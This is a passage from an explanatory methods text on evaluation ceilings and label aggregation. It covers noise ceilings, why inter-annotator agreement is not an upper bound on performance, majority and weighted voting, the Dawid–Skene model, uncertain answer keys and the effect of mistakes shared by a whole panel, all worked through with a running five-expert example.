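The ceiling for ratings is the square root of their reliability, and the shrinkage factor for accuracy follows the same rule. When experts use two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2A − 1, or 0.50 in the running example. The shrinkage factor is the square root of that kappa, 0.707.

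Ratings from a study of walking routes illustrate the calculation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts from street photographs how safe a place feels. They tested it on 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs, collected in 70 sessions. Participants rated how safe they would feel at each spot on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people who saw the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

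Parkinson and colleagues estimated the reliability by randomly dividing each photograph's raters into two halves, averaging the ratings in each half and correlating the two sets of averages. Over 2,000 random divisions, the mean correlation was 0.356. This is the reliability of half the raters, and the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 gives 0.525 for all of them. The ceiling is the square root of 0.525, which is 0.725, although Parkinson and colleagues give it as 0.737. Their system's predictions correlated 0.262 with the average ratings, which is about 36% of the ceiling with either figure.

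The raters disagreed a great deal, but their disagreement can explain only part of the weak correlation, because a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.72. Without that ceiling, a reader might blame the raters for all of it. A second system scored 44% higher on the benchmark used to develop it but did no better on the new photographs, with a correlation of 0.250. Noisy ratings cannot explain this, because both systems were far below the ceiling and a better one could have scored higher. Parkinson and colleagues point instead to the small training set of 49 images and its difference from the streets where they used the system.

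They also note two limits of their estimate. The formula assumes a fixed number of ratings per photograph, but the actual number ranged from 5 to 65. The ceiling also applies only to agreement with people like these participants, because another group might find different streets threatening.

### Noise ceilings in neuroscience

Parkinson and colleagues call their limit a noise ceiling, a term from neuroscience. Neuroscientists build models that predict how part of the brain will respond to a picture or sound. They test the predictions against brain scans, but a scanner records a different response each time a person sees the same picture, so even a model that described the brain perfectly would predict some of the measurements wrongly. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues define the noise ceiling as the expected performance of the true model, given the noise in the test data (*Methods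 for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, 2019).

This definition leaves out other reasons a model might fall short, such as too little training data. An expert panel's ceiling leaves them out too, since it measures only how much of a scheme's shortfall the answer key can explain.

Lage-Castellanos and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the ceiling. One is the split-half method that Parkinson and colleagues used. The other is to estimate the variance of the signal and of the noise, then simulate many noisy measurements to see how well the noise-free signal predicts them. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues derived a formula that gives the same answer as the simulation without the computing time. In their simulations, the formula came close to the split-half estimate when they measured noise by how much responses varied between scanning runs.

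Other neuroscientists report a range for this score, which doesn't require an estimate of the noise. Kriegeskorte (2015) explains how to find both ends of the range when several people have taken part in an experiment. The upper end comes from comparing each person's data with the average of the whole group, because no model can match the individuals better, on average, than the group average does. This end is slightly too high because each person's noise is part of the average. The lower end comes from leaving each person out of the average before making the comparison. This end is slightly too low because the average of the remaining people is a noisy substitute for the truth. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, tested the range on simulated data from 12 people, where they knew the true model, and that model's score fell within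 the range.

Papers use "noise ceiling" for different figures, so a reader should check which one a paper is using. Ritchie (2022), for example, calls the leave-one-out figure an estimate of the noise ceiling itself, while Kriegeskorte treats it as only the ceiling's lower end.

The same procedure works for the panel of five. If the experts' mistakes are independent, an average expert will match the majority of all five on 85.9% of claims. If their own vote is left out and ties are broken at random, they will match the majority of the other four on 81.3%. The ceiling of 85.4% lies between these two percentages. Unlike the algebra, this method uses the labels directly and doesn't require the experts to be equally accurate. But if the whole panel shares a mistake, both percentages will overestimate a correct answerer's score.

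### Questions without a single correct label

The derivations so far assume that each question has a right answer that experts can miss. A question about which emotion a sentence expresses may not have one. An answerer can still predict which label a person will choose, but disagreement between people limits how often the prediction can be right. If 60% of people would label a sentence "joy" and 40% "surprise", the best prediction is "joy", and it will be wrong for 40% of them.

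The lowest possible error on an item is therefore one minus the share of people who choose its most common label. Statisticians call the average of this error over all items the Bayes error. For the panel of five, the experimenter could estimate it from the share of experts in the majority on each claim. If 75 claims were unanimous and 125 had a lone dissenter, the best possible answerer would match a randomly chosen expert on 87.5% of claims. If 115 were unanimous, 5 had a lone dissenter and 80 split three to two, the figure would be 83.5%, although average agreement is the same in both cases.

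Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applies this approach to GoEmotions, a collection of short texts with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral category. As an additional limit, Inoshita uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It starts from the entropy H of the labels on an item, which measures in bits how unpredictable they are. If there are K possible labels and an answerer is wrong with probability e, then:

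H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The more unpredictable the labels are, the larger e has to be. In the example of "joy" and "surprise", H is 0.97 bits. With seven possible labels, Fano's inequality gives a minimum error of 14.5%, but the true minimum is 40%. The inequality is weaker because it uses only the total unpredictability, so it must hold for every distribution of labels with that total. Inoshita therefore uses the Bayes error as the main ceiling and reports the Fano limit beside it. With two labels, as in the running example, the last term is zero and the two limits are the same.

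A harder problem is that GoEmotions has only about 3.4 annotators per text. If three people happen to agree, the text looks perfectly predictable, even though a fourth might have disagreed. Scoring a model against the same three labels adds to the problem, because the same chance variation in the labels then affects both the ceiling and the score. To avoid this, Inoshita randomly splits each text's annotators into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other. With five experts, three would go into the first group and two into the second.

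The split removes the circularity but leaves too few labels for a precise answer. Inoshita grouped the emotions into seven categories and tested a widely available classifier, which was wrong 38.8% of the time. Treating the observed shares as exact gave a lowest possible error of 25.8%, while a method that corrects for the small number of annotators gave 39.1%. The classifier could therefore improve by 13 percentage points if the lower estimate is right, but has already reached the limit if the higher one is.

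Inoshita also tried to separate real ambiguity from careless labelling. Across these choices, the share of the classifier's error that no model could remove ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible predictor, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of a faulty estimate. The only conclusion that held under every check was that at least about 33% of the error was unavoidable.

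This is a reason not to quote a single ceiling based on three labels per item. The method also addresses a different question from the one about the 200 claims, because it counts a lasting difference between people as unavoidable. If the difference exists because an expert missed a sentence in the documents, it is a mistake, and a good scheme should not try to predict it.

### Whether agreement is itself the limit

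Many researchers skip these calculations and treat the agreement rate as the ceiling. They reason that if people agree on only 75% of items, a machine can't be expected to do better. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers on language processing that explicitly state this view, some by leading researchers. None of the papers cited a source for it, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one.

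The search service collected about 100 papers and found counterexamples in six of them, where 20 systems scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The median agreement for these systems was 0.75 and their median performance was 0.836. Because the search was for exceptions, the count doesn't show how common they are. Some of the comparisons also set a kappa against a system's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive labels that are right with the share of positives it finds. The two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero.

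Boguslav and Cohen argue that the exceptions aren't just noise, because performance and agreement rise together across the 20 systems. This is weak evidence, since easy tasks produce both high agreement and high performance. The two would rise together even if the exceptions were due to luck.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, removed these doubts with a simulation. Two simulated annotators labelled items by the same rule, but with a large random element, so each would often have labelled the same item differently a second time. The researchers trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels. On 100 new items, averaged over 100 runs, the model reached an F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who reached only 0.58 against each other. The kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16. The model scored higher because it always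 chose the label it had learned was more likely, so comparing it with an annotator involved one source of randomness instead of two.

Richie and colleagues then made the annotators more consistent, gave them different thresholds, hid some of the annotators' information from the model, and added noise to the model's answers. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. Richie and colleagues chose the settings themselves, so this count doesn't show how often the same thing happens in practice. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. The model fell below their agreement mostly when it was noisy and lacked important information.

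For two-way labels, the result can be derived without a simulation. A mistake by either expert can cause a mismatch between them, but a perfect answerer differs from an expert only when that expert is wrong. Two experts who are each right on 85.4% of claims match each other on 75%, while the perfect answerer matches either of them on 85.4%. If each expert's accuracy is a, the perfect answerer's score exceeds the experts' agreement rate by (1 − a)(2a − 1), which is positive whenever the experts are better than chance but not perfect.

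*TamilEOT*, a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, has a large gap of this kind. According to *TamilEOT* (2026), two sources of labels agreed on only 62.3% of the test clips. One person checked the final labels by listening to a sample of 197 clips, and found them right on 99.3% of clips where the sources had agreed and 93.5% where they had not. Weighting these figures by how common each kind of clip was gives an overall label accuracy of 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%, well above the agreement rate, so agreement was not the limit. The formula for two equally accurate labellers would have given a ceiling of 75%, which is also too low because the final labels were much more accurate than the formula assumes. Checking the final labels directly is preferable where the experimenter has the resources, though this check depended on a single listener, who was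 wrong on three of the 197 clips.

A similar confusion arises when researchers treat a typical rater's agreement with a group as the highest possible score. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that are now old on 20 sets of human judgements. Its "upper bound" was how well individual raters agreed with the combined judgement of all the raters. On ratings of cooking recipes this was 0.65, but three of the six models in the main comparison exceeded it, and GPT-4o reached 0.78. This was possible because a model can be less noisy than a typical rater. With an ICC of 0.25, one expert's ratings have a correlation of 0.63 with the mean of a panel of five that includes that expert, while a perfect predictor's have a correlation of 0.79.

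Mistaking agreement for the ceiling can lead researchers to stop too early. Richie and colleagues give the example of SimLex-999, a set of word-similarity ratings. Its creators collected new ratings partly because programs had reached the level of human agreement on older sets, which they thought left no room for improvement. In the running example, a scheme that scored 75% against one expert would also seem to have no room to improve. By the formula, its true accuracy would be 85.4%, the same as an expert's, and it would still be wrong on 29 of the 200 claims.

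*Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that researchers still often treat agreement as an upper limit on model performance, despite the evidence against doing so. Richie and colleagues suspect that the idea survives because, for a long time, most models were too crude to exceed that limit. In Boguslav and Cohen's full collection, which includes the systems that fell short, the median system scored 0.138 below the annotators' agreement. Most of the scores Bavaresco and colleagues report are also below their "upper bound".

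The claim is partly true. Boguslav and Cohen quote a statement by Resnik and Lin about "our ability to measure automated performance", which unreliable labels do limit. Lower agreement generally means a lower ceiling and more shrinkage, even though the ceiling is higher than the agreement rate. Agreement also gives some indication of how hard a task is. *SemClinBr*, which describes a collection of annotated Portuguese clinical notes, attributes this use of agreement to an earlier study that denied agreement was an upper limit. In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48.

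A second expert graded with the first expert's labels as the key would score 75%, the rate at which the two agree. Under the derivation's assumptions, a scheme scores above 75% exactly when its true accuracy is higher than the experts'. Without independence, a scheme can also score above 75% by repeating the mistakes in the key, even if it is no more accurate than the experts.

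## How to combine labels by majority, weighting or a statistical model

Five experts can provide a much better answer key than one. If the experts in the example make their mistakes independently, one expert's labels are right on 85.4% of the 200 claims, and the majority label of all five is right on 97.5%. These percentages are also the highest accuracy the experiment can show with each answer key. More complex methods give better experts more weight, or estimate the experts' accuracy and the correct labels together. All of these methods can fail badly if the experts share mistakes.

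### Majority vote

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how reliable a majority is when every voter is equally accurate and votes independently. A majority of five is right when at least three of the experts are right. With a = 0.854, the probabilities that five, four and three experts are right add up to:

a⁵ + 5a⁴(1 − a) + 10a³(1 − a)² = 0.453 + 0.389 + 0.133 = 0.975

| Experts in the majority vote | Key accuracy | Wrong labels among 200 | A true gain of 10 points appears as |
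|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.4% | 29 | 7.1 points |
| 3 | 94.2% | 12 | 8.8 points |
| 5 | 97.5% | 5 | 9.5 points |
| 7 | 98.9% | 2 | 9.8 points |

A majority vote helps only if each expert is right more often than not. If five experts each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and adding more such experts lowers that further. Experts on a panel with high average accuracy can still be right less than half the time on the hardest claims.

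Condorcet's formula implies that the reliability of a majority label depends on the margin of votes, not on the size of the panel or the proportion of votes, as List (2002) emphasises in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. Each expert is right with odds of 0.854 to 0.146, or 5.83 to 1. When three experts outvote two, two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one, so the majority is right with probability 85.4%, the same as a single expert. When four outvote one, the margin is three votes and the odds are 5.83³ to 1, or about 198 to 1, a probability of 99.5%.

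Almost all of the five wrong labels in the key should therefore be among the 31 or so claims on which the experts split three to two. If the experimenter can collect more labels, they are best used on those claims. Two more experts can't overturn a four-to-one majority, so asking them about only the 31 contested claims gives the same key as asking them about all 200.

These figures assume that the two labels are equally common. When one label is rare, a bare majority for it is weak evidence. Suppose that 90% of the claims are really supported, and three of five experts mark a claim "not supported". The odds before the vote are 9 to 1 that the claim is supported. The vote multiplies the odds of "not supported" by only 5.83, so the claim still has a 61% probability of being supported.

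A panel with an even number of experts can tie. If the experimenter breaks ties by tossing a coin, a panel of four is right on 94.2% of claims, exactly the same as a panel of three. If every tie becomes "not supported", the key will contain too many of those labels. It is better to ask a fifth expert to label the tied claims, of which there would be about 19. The key would then be identical to one from five experts who had labelled everything, though the experimenter would have fewer labels from which to measure agreement. With more than two labels, even five experts can tie, for example by splitting two, two and one.

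### Weighting the experts by accuracy

When some experts are much better than others, an equal vote can be less accurate than the best expert alone. Suppose three experts judge claims independently and are right on 90%, 70% and 70% of them. The majority is right if the best expert and at least one other are right (0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819), or if the best expert is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.49 = 0.049). The total is 86.8%, which is lower than the 90% the experimenter would get by using only the best expert's labels.

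Probability theory gives the best weights. Suppose both labels are equally likely before anyone votes, and an expert with accuracy p marks a claim "supported". The expert does this with probability p if the claim is supported and 1 − p if it isn't, so the vote multiplies the odds of "supported" by p/(1 − p). If the experts make independent mistakes, their votes multiply the odds one after another. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each expert's vote should count for:

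w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The label with the larger total then goes into the key. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush (1982) with showing that no other rule makes fewer mistakes when the experts' accuracies are known and their mistakes are independent. An expert who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts for the opposite label.

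In the example, the best expert's weight is 2.20 and each of the others' is 0.85. The two weaker experts have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can't outvote the best expert, and the key is right on 90% of claims. They could outvote the best expert if each were right on more than 75% of claims. Adding more weaker experts can also raise the key's accuracy. With one expert at 90% and four at 70%, the weighted vote is right on 91.7% of claims, compared with 89.0% for a simple majority.

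For K > 2 labels, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives a similar weight, ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)), assuming mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong labels. An expert who is right half the time then has a positive weight, because two experts are unlikely to choose the same wrong label by chance. *Beyond Majority Voting* also proves that a simple majority is best when all experts are equally accurate, as the five in the running example are.

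### Where the accuracies come from

The most direct way to measure an expert's accuracy is to mix in hidden test items whose correct labels the experimenter has established independently. The expert's past answers can also work, if the questions were similar and someone later found out which answers were right. Without either, the experimenter has to infer accuracy from how often each expert agrees with the others.

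Weighting experts by accuracy estimated from a few known-answer items can make the key less accurate than a simple majority would. Suppose three experts are each right on 85% of claims, but on 20 known-answer items one happens to get 19 right and the others get 15 each. The lucky expert's weight is 2.94 and the others' are 1.10 each, so the lucky expert decides every label. The key is then 85% accurate, compared with 93.9% under a simple majority. An expert who got all 20 right would have an infinite weight.

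For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, p̂ − ½, where p̂ is the share of past answers that were right. In this example the weights are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.25, so the two less lucky experts can outvote the third. However, this rule gives too little weight to a single excellent expert. If the experts really were right on 90%, 70% and 70% of claims, the weights would be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and a disagreement between the best expert and the other two would end in a tie.

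Weighting often changes little in practice, because it matters only when it changes which label wins. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared methods in a simulation with twelve annotators, two of whom were adversarial and so usually wrong. With seven labels per item, a simple majority was right on 91.0% of items and a vote weighted by reliability on 93.2%. With three labels per item, both were right on 81.2%. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the two methods differed by less than 0.01 percentage points at every panel size. An expert panel is unlikely to include anyone who is usually wrong, so a simple majority is a reasonable default unless the experimenter has good evidence that the experts differ widely in reliability.

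### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the experts' accuracy and the correct labels at the same time. Their problem came from medicine, where different clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, describe a procedure that repeats two calculations until the results stop changing:

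1. Guess the correct label for every claim, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each expert gives each label when the correct label is "supported" and when it is "not supported". This is the expert's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every claim.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a claim with an 80% probability of being supported counts as 0.8 of a supported claim and 0.2 of an unsupported one.

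An error table contains more information than a single accuracy figure. A strict expert might miss many supported claims but almost never accept an unsupported one. A "supported" vote from that expert is therefore strong evidence, and the model gives it more weight than the same expert's "not supported" vote.

Suppose experts A, B and C label 20 claims as S ("supported") or N ("not supported"). The last column shows the result of one round of the procedure.

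| Number of claims | A | B | C | Majority | Probability of "supported" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | S | S | S | S | 99.8% |
| 4 | S | S | N | S | 96.8% |
| 1 | S | N | S | S | 84.8% |
| 1 | N | S | S | S | 84.8% |
| 1 | S | N | N | N | 28.5% |
| 1 | N | S | N | N | 28.5% |
| 1 | N | N | S | N | 6.8% |
| 5 | N | N | N | N | 0.5% |

The majority marks 12 claims "supported" and 8 "not supported". Comparing each expert with the majority gives the error tables:

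| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says S when the majority is S | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Says N when the majority is N | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

C alone marked four claims "not supported". For each one, the odds of "supported" before any votes are 12 to 8, or 1.5. A says "supported" on 11/12 of supported claims and 1/8 of unsupported ones, so A's vote multiplies the odds by 7.33, and B's does the same. C says "not supported" on 4/12 of supported claims and 7/8 of unsupported ones, so C's vote multiplies the odds by 0.38. The final odds are 1.5 × 7.33 × 7.33 × 0.38, or about 31 to 1, a 96.8% probability that the claim is supported.

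C's dissent gets little weight because C dissents often. It divides the odds of "supported" by 2.6, while the same vote from B would divide them by 10.5. If C is careless, this weighting is better than a simple majority, which counts every vote equally.

But C may be the only expert who read the appendices, where the documents contradict those four claims. If C is right about them, and the majority is right about the other 16, then C is right on 19 of the 20 claims, while A and B are right on 14 each. The error tables give the opposite ranking, with 15 for C and 18 each for A and B. A second round of the procedure makes this worse, lowering C's estimated accuracy from 75% to 71% and raising the probability that the four claims are supported to 97.1%. The model judges who is right only by who agrees with whom, which is why *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex,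 and Multi-Object Annotation Tasks* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". Known-answer items could correct this if they included claims of the kind that A and B got wrong.

The model can also fail when experts have different specialities. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a case with two types of item and workers who are good at only one type. The model gives these specialists most of the weight, even on the type they are bad at, and does worse than a simple majority. It does better than a majority when its assumptions hold and most workers are guessing, because it can identify the few who know the answers. In the retail simulation, which had no such specialists, Dawid–Skene was right on 97.0% of items with seven labels each, well above both kinds of vote. Even without adversarial annotators, it was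 3.0 to 3.5 points more accurate than either.

The error tables become unreliable when there are many possible labels and few claims. With L labels, each expert's table has L(L − 1) free entries, which is 2 for two labels and 20 for five. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits chance patterns in the data. One remedy is a simpler version that estimates only one accuracy per expert. Another is to start from prior information about the experts' quality or common mistakes, which the R package in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* allows.

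Dawid and Skene's model assumes that an expert is equally accurate on all claims with the same correct label. An extension called GLAD drops this assumption. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the probability that an expert is right:

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the expert's ability and β is how easy the claim is. When β is zero, every expert has a 50% chance of labelling the claim correctly. This model describes contested claims better, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts make, because it usually rates a claim they agree on as easy.

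### Keys that keep the uncertainty

Majority vote treats a claim that split the experts three to two the same as a unanimous one. An answer key can instead record a probability for each label, and the experimenter can use that probability as the score for giving that label. If the key gives "supported" a probability of 0.85, a scheme that answers "supported" scores 0.85 of a point and one that answers "not supported" scores 0.15.

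Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, applied this idea to the diagnosis of skin conditions from photographs. For each case, dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought possible, out of 419. Earlier work had given a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second place and so on, and had treated the condition with the most points as the truth. Stutz and colleagues instead built a statistical model of how the rankings arise and used it to draw 1,000 sets of plausible probabilities for the conditions in each case. They then checked how often a classifier's predictions included the most probable condition in each set.

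In one of their cases, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Which of the two ranked higher could change from one draw to the next. One classifier included hemangioma but not melanoma among its three predictions, and another included both. The first classifier's predictions contained the top condition in 70% of the draws under one of the statistical models, and the second classifier's did in all of them. An answer key with a single diagnosis would have hidden this, and both classifiers might have received full marks.

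Stutz and colleagues found substantial uncertainty about the top condition in at least a quarter of the cases. One classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Scoring against the usual answer key generally overestimated the classifiers' performance.

The same approach is simple with two labels. Suppose the experimenter starts with no view about what share of experts would call a claim supported, then sees five experts' votes. After a three-to-two vote for "supported", the probability that most experts would choose that label is 66%. After a four-to-one vote it is 89%, and after a unanimous vote 98%. If the votes on the 200 claims split as they would if experts made mistakes independently, a scheme that always chose the majority label would score only about 90%.

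The 66% is much lower than the 85.4% from Condorcet's formula because the method uses only the five votes on each claim, without assuming that the experts are equally accurate on every claim. It also estimates what most experts would say rather than the correct answer. With enough experts, the majority view becomes certain, but it may still be wrong.

These probabilities depend on how much the experimenter trusts the experts. Stutz and colleagues represent this trust with a setting they call reliability. They have no good way to choose its value, so they repeat the evaluation over a range of values. This is more honest than choosing a convenient value, but it gives the experimenter a range of scores to report.

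*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) combines an uncertain key with error tables like Dawid and Skene's. Annotators judge AI systems' answers directly, for example as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The method estimates the probability of each verdict on an answer, uses those probabilities to calculate the answer's average credit, and scores the system by averaging the credits across its answers. Bonagiri and colleagues focus mainly on whether the ranking of systems stays the same when some annotators drop out.

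The STABLEVAL paper tested its method on simulated data with known true scores. When 40% of the annotators were adversarial, the mean squared error was 0.0084 for majority vote, 0.0055 for STABLEVAL and 0.0035 for Dawid–Skene with a single label per item. The paper claims that STABLEVAL had consistently lower error than majority vote, but in its own results majority vote had the lower error in 6 of the 24 settings, including the one with only three labels per item and the one with no adversarial annotators. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in all 24. Even with 40% adversarial annotators, all three methods ordered at least 98.8% of system pairs correctly, by the paper's measure of ranking accuracy.

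The results on real data are also mixed:

| Data | Systems | Annotators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 6 | 65 | STABLEVAL's ranking varied least when annotators dropped out |
| ConvAbuse (abusive conversations) | 2 | 8 | No difference |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 2 | 169 | No difference |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 6 | 2 | STABLEVAL's ranking varied most |

With only two systems to rank, ConvAbuse and QAGS were weak tests. On MT-Bench, the average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.197 under STABLEVAL and 0.259 under majority vote. With all the annotators included, both methods ranked the six systems in the same order, but the scores differed much more between the methods. The chatbot Vicuna scored 0.478 under majority vote and 0.622 under STABLEVAL, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. An experimenter who reports a scheme's accuracy,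 and not just its rank, should therefore say how much the figure depends on the method of combining labels.

Keeping the uncertainty in the answer key doesn't raise the highest score an answerer can get. If the five experts make independent mistakes and the key contains the exact probabilities from Condorcet's formula, a perfectly correct answerer scores 95.7% on average, compared with 97.5% against a plain majority. The answerer loses a little credit on every contested claim, even where the majority is right. On claims where nobody can tell which label is right, every answer gets about half a point, so the scores don't measure skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the related point that, under ordinary scoring, an expert and a random labeller may score the same when the key is uncertain enough.

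### When the whole panel makes the same mistake

Condorcet's formula, log-odds weights, Dawid–Skene and STABLEVAL all assume that, among items with the same correct label, one expert's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Stutz and colleagues make a similar assumption about their dermatologists. This assumption can easily fail when experts work from the same documents and instructions.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines panels that violate Condorcet's independence assumption, which requires that votes be related only through the truth. Experts on many panels also share evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads all of them. As such a panel grows, the accuracy of its majority approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which may be well below 100%.

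Suppose that all five experts in the running example are wrong on 10% of the claims, perhaps because an ambiguous sentence in the instructions led them all to apply the wrong standard. On the other 90%, each is independently right with probability 5/6. Two experts always agree on the shared mistakes. On the remaining claims they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their overall agreement is:

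0.10 + 0.90 × ((5/6)² + (1/6)²) = 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75

This is the same 75% as before, but the key is much less accurate. On the 90% of claims without a shared mistake, the majority of five is right 96.5% of the time, so it is right on 0.90 × 0.965 = 86.8% of all claims. A larger panel would remove more of the individual mistakes but none of the shared ones, so its key could never be more than 90% accurate.

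| | All mistakes independent | Shared mistakes on 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two experts | 75% | 75% |
| Expected number of unanimous claims | 91 | 92 |
| Expected number with a lone dissenter | 78 | 73 |
| Expected number that split three to two | 31 | 35 |
| Accuracy of one expert | 85.4% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five | 97.5% | 86.8% |
| Limit for a very large panel | 100% | 90% |

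The numbers of unanimous and split claims are too similar between the columns to reveal the problem. The number that split three to two would vary by about 5 by chance alone, which is more than the difference between the columns. With more claims, the experimenter could distinguish these two cases, but not every possible case. Suppose the experts were all right, instead of all wrong, on the same 10% of claims, because those claims were easy. The expected number of claims with each split would be the same, but the majority would be right on 96.8% of all claims instead of 86.8%. However many claims the experts label, the experimenter can't tell from their agreement which of these ceilings applies.

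The ceiling could also be higher than the figure calculated by assuming independent mistakes. An earlier example had 75 unanimous claims and 125 with a lone dissenter, which also gives 75% agreement. If the lone dissenter was wrong every time and the unanimous labels were all correct, the majority would be right on all 200 claims and the ceiling would be 100%. To determine the ceiling, the experimenter therefore needs to know how the mistakes overlap as well as the agreement rate.

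None of the more elaborate methods would correct the errors in the key. The experts in the example are equally accurate, so weighting them by accuracy changes nothing. Dawid–Skene and STABLEVAL would assign a probability near 100% to every unanimous label, including the wrong labels on the 20 claims that every expert gets wrong. The kind of key Stutz and colleagues propose would give the wrong label a probability of 98% on those claims, and adding more experts would raise that figure.

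Shared mistakes can also rank a less accurate scheme above a more accurate one. A perfectly correct scheme would score 86.8% against the majority of five. A scheme that always gives the experts' usual answer would be correct on 90% of claims and repeat the shared mistake on the other 10%. It would match the majority on all the shared mistakes and on 96.5% of the other claims, so it would score 96.8%, 10 points higher than the perfectly correct scheme.

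### Keeping only the claims on which experts agree

Some experimenters drop every claim on which the experts disagree. *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) recommends this, but shows that even the remaining labels contain more noise than a high kappa suggests. Its model divides items into easy ones, on which all annotators agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator effectively tosses a coin. Annotators sometimes agree on a hard item by chance, and it then looks just like an easy one.

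Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items and agree on 900, using both labels equally often. Kappa is 0.8, which many researchers consider good. But if the annotators guess on hard items, they will agree on about half of them by luck. Since they disagreed on 100 items, there were probably about 200 hard ones, and about 100 of the 900 agreed labels are luck. Allowing for chance variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit at 13.8% of the agreed labels, with 95% confidence. To keep that limit at 5%, the annotators could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 items.

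Extra annotators help a great deal, because several people guessing at random rarely all choose the same label. With three annotators and the same 800 easy items, the limit falls to 7.7%. With five, unanimous agreement on 660 of 1,000 items gives a limit of 5%, even though kappa is only about 0.64. A panel with a modest kappa can therefore produce cleaner agreed labels than a pair with a high kappa.

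By the same reasoning, five tossed coins all match one time in sixteen, so if the experts were unanimous on 91 of the 200 claims, about 7 of those would be hard claims on which they agreed by luck. About half of those 7 labels would still be right, since there are only two labels to choose from.

But the model assumes that annotators toss their coins independently and that agreement on easy items is correct. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman acknowledge that the model is simplified, and suggest adding degrees of difficulty and occasional errors on easy items. Neither addition would account for a mistake that the whole panel shares.

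When experts share mistakes, dropping the contested claims makes the key less accurate. In the example, about 20 of the 92 unanimous claims are mislabeled, so a key containing only those claims would be 78% accurate, compared with 86.8% for the majority on all 200. Even labels from a three-to-two vote are more accurate, at 83%. If the experimenter could establish the correct answers to 20 randomly chosen unanimous claims without relying on the panel, about four of the labels should turn out to be wrong, whereas almost certainly none would be if all mistakes were independent.

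## How to settle disagreements by adjudication

When experts settle a disagreement by vote, they can overrule the only one who read the appendix that contradicts a claim. In adjudication, that expert can show the passage to someone else. The experimenter should finish adjudication before the panel sees any answers from the scheme under test, because those answers could otherwise influence the answer key used to score the scheme.

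### A third expert decides

In the simplest procedure, two experts label every item and a third labels only the items on which they differ. In *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography*, for example, pairs of ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina, a third graded those they disagreed about, and the researchers took the median grade. When there are only two possible labels, the procedure gives the same answer key as a majority vote of three experts, but the third expert labels only about 50 of the 200 claims, so the key takes about 450 labels instead of 600.

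A third expert who works this way adds only a vote. When a panel of five splits three to two, the majority is only as reliable as one expert, so letting a sixth expert decide would not make the key more accurate unless that expert is better than the others. An adjudicator therefore has to be more accurate than the panel or know something that the vote left out. A third expert who sees the earlier labels can also do harm by anchoring on the first one, so this procedure should be blind.

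### A senior expert reviews both arguments

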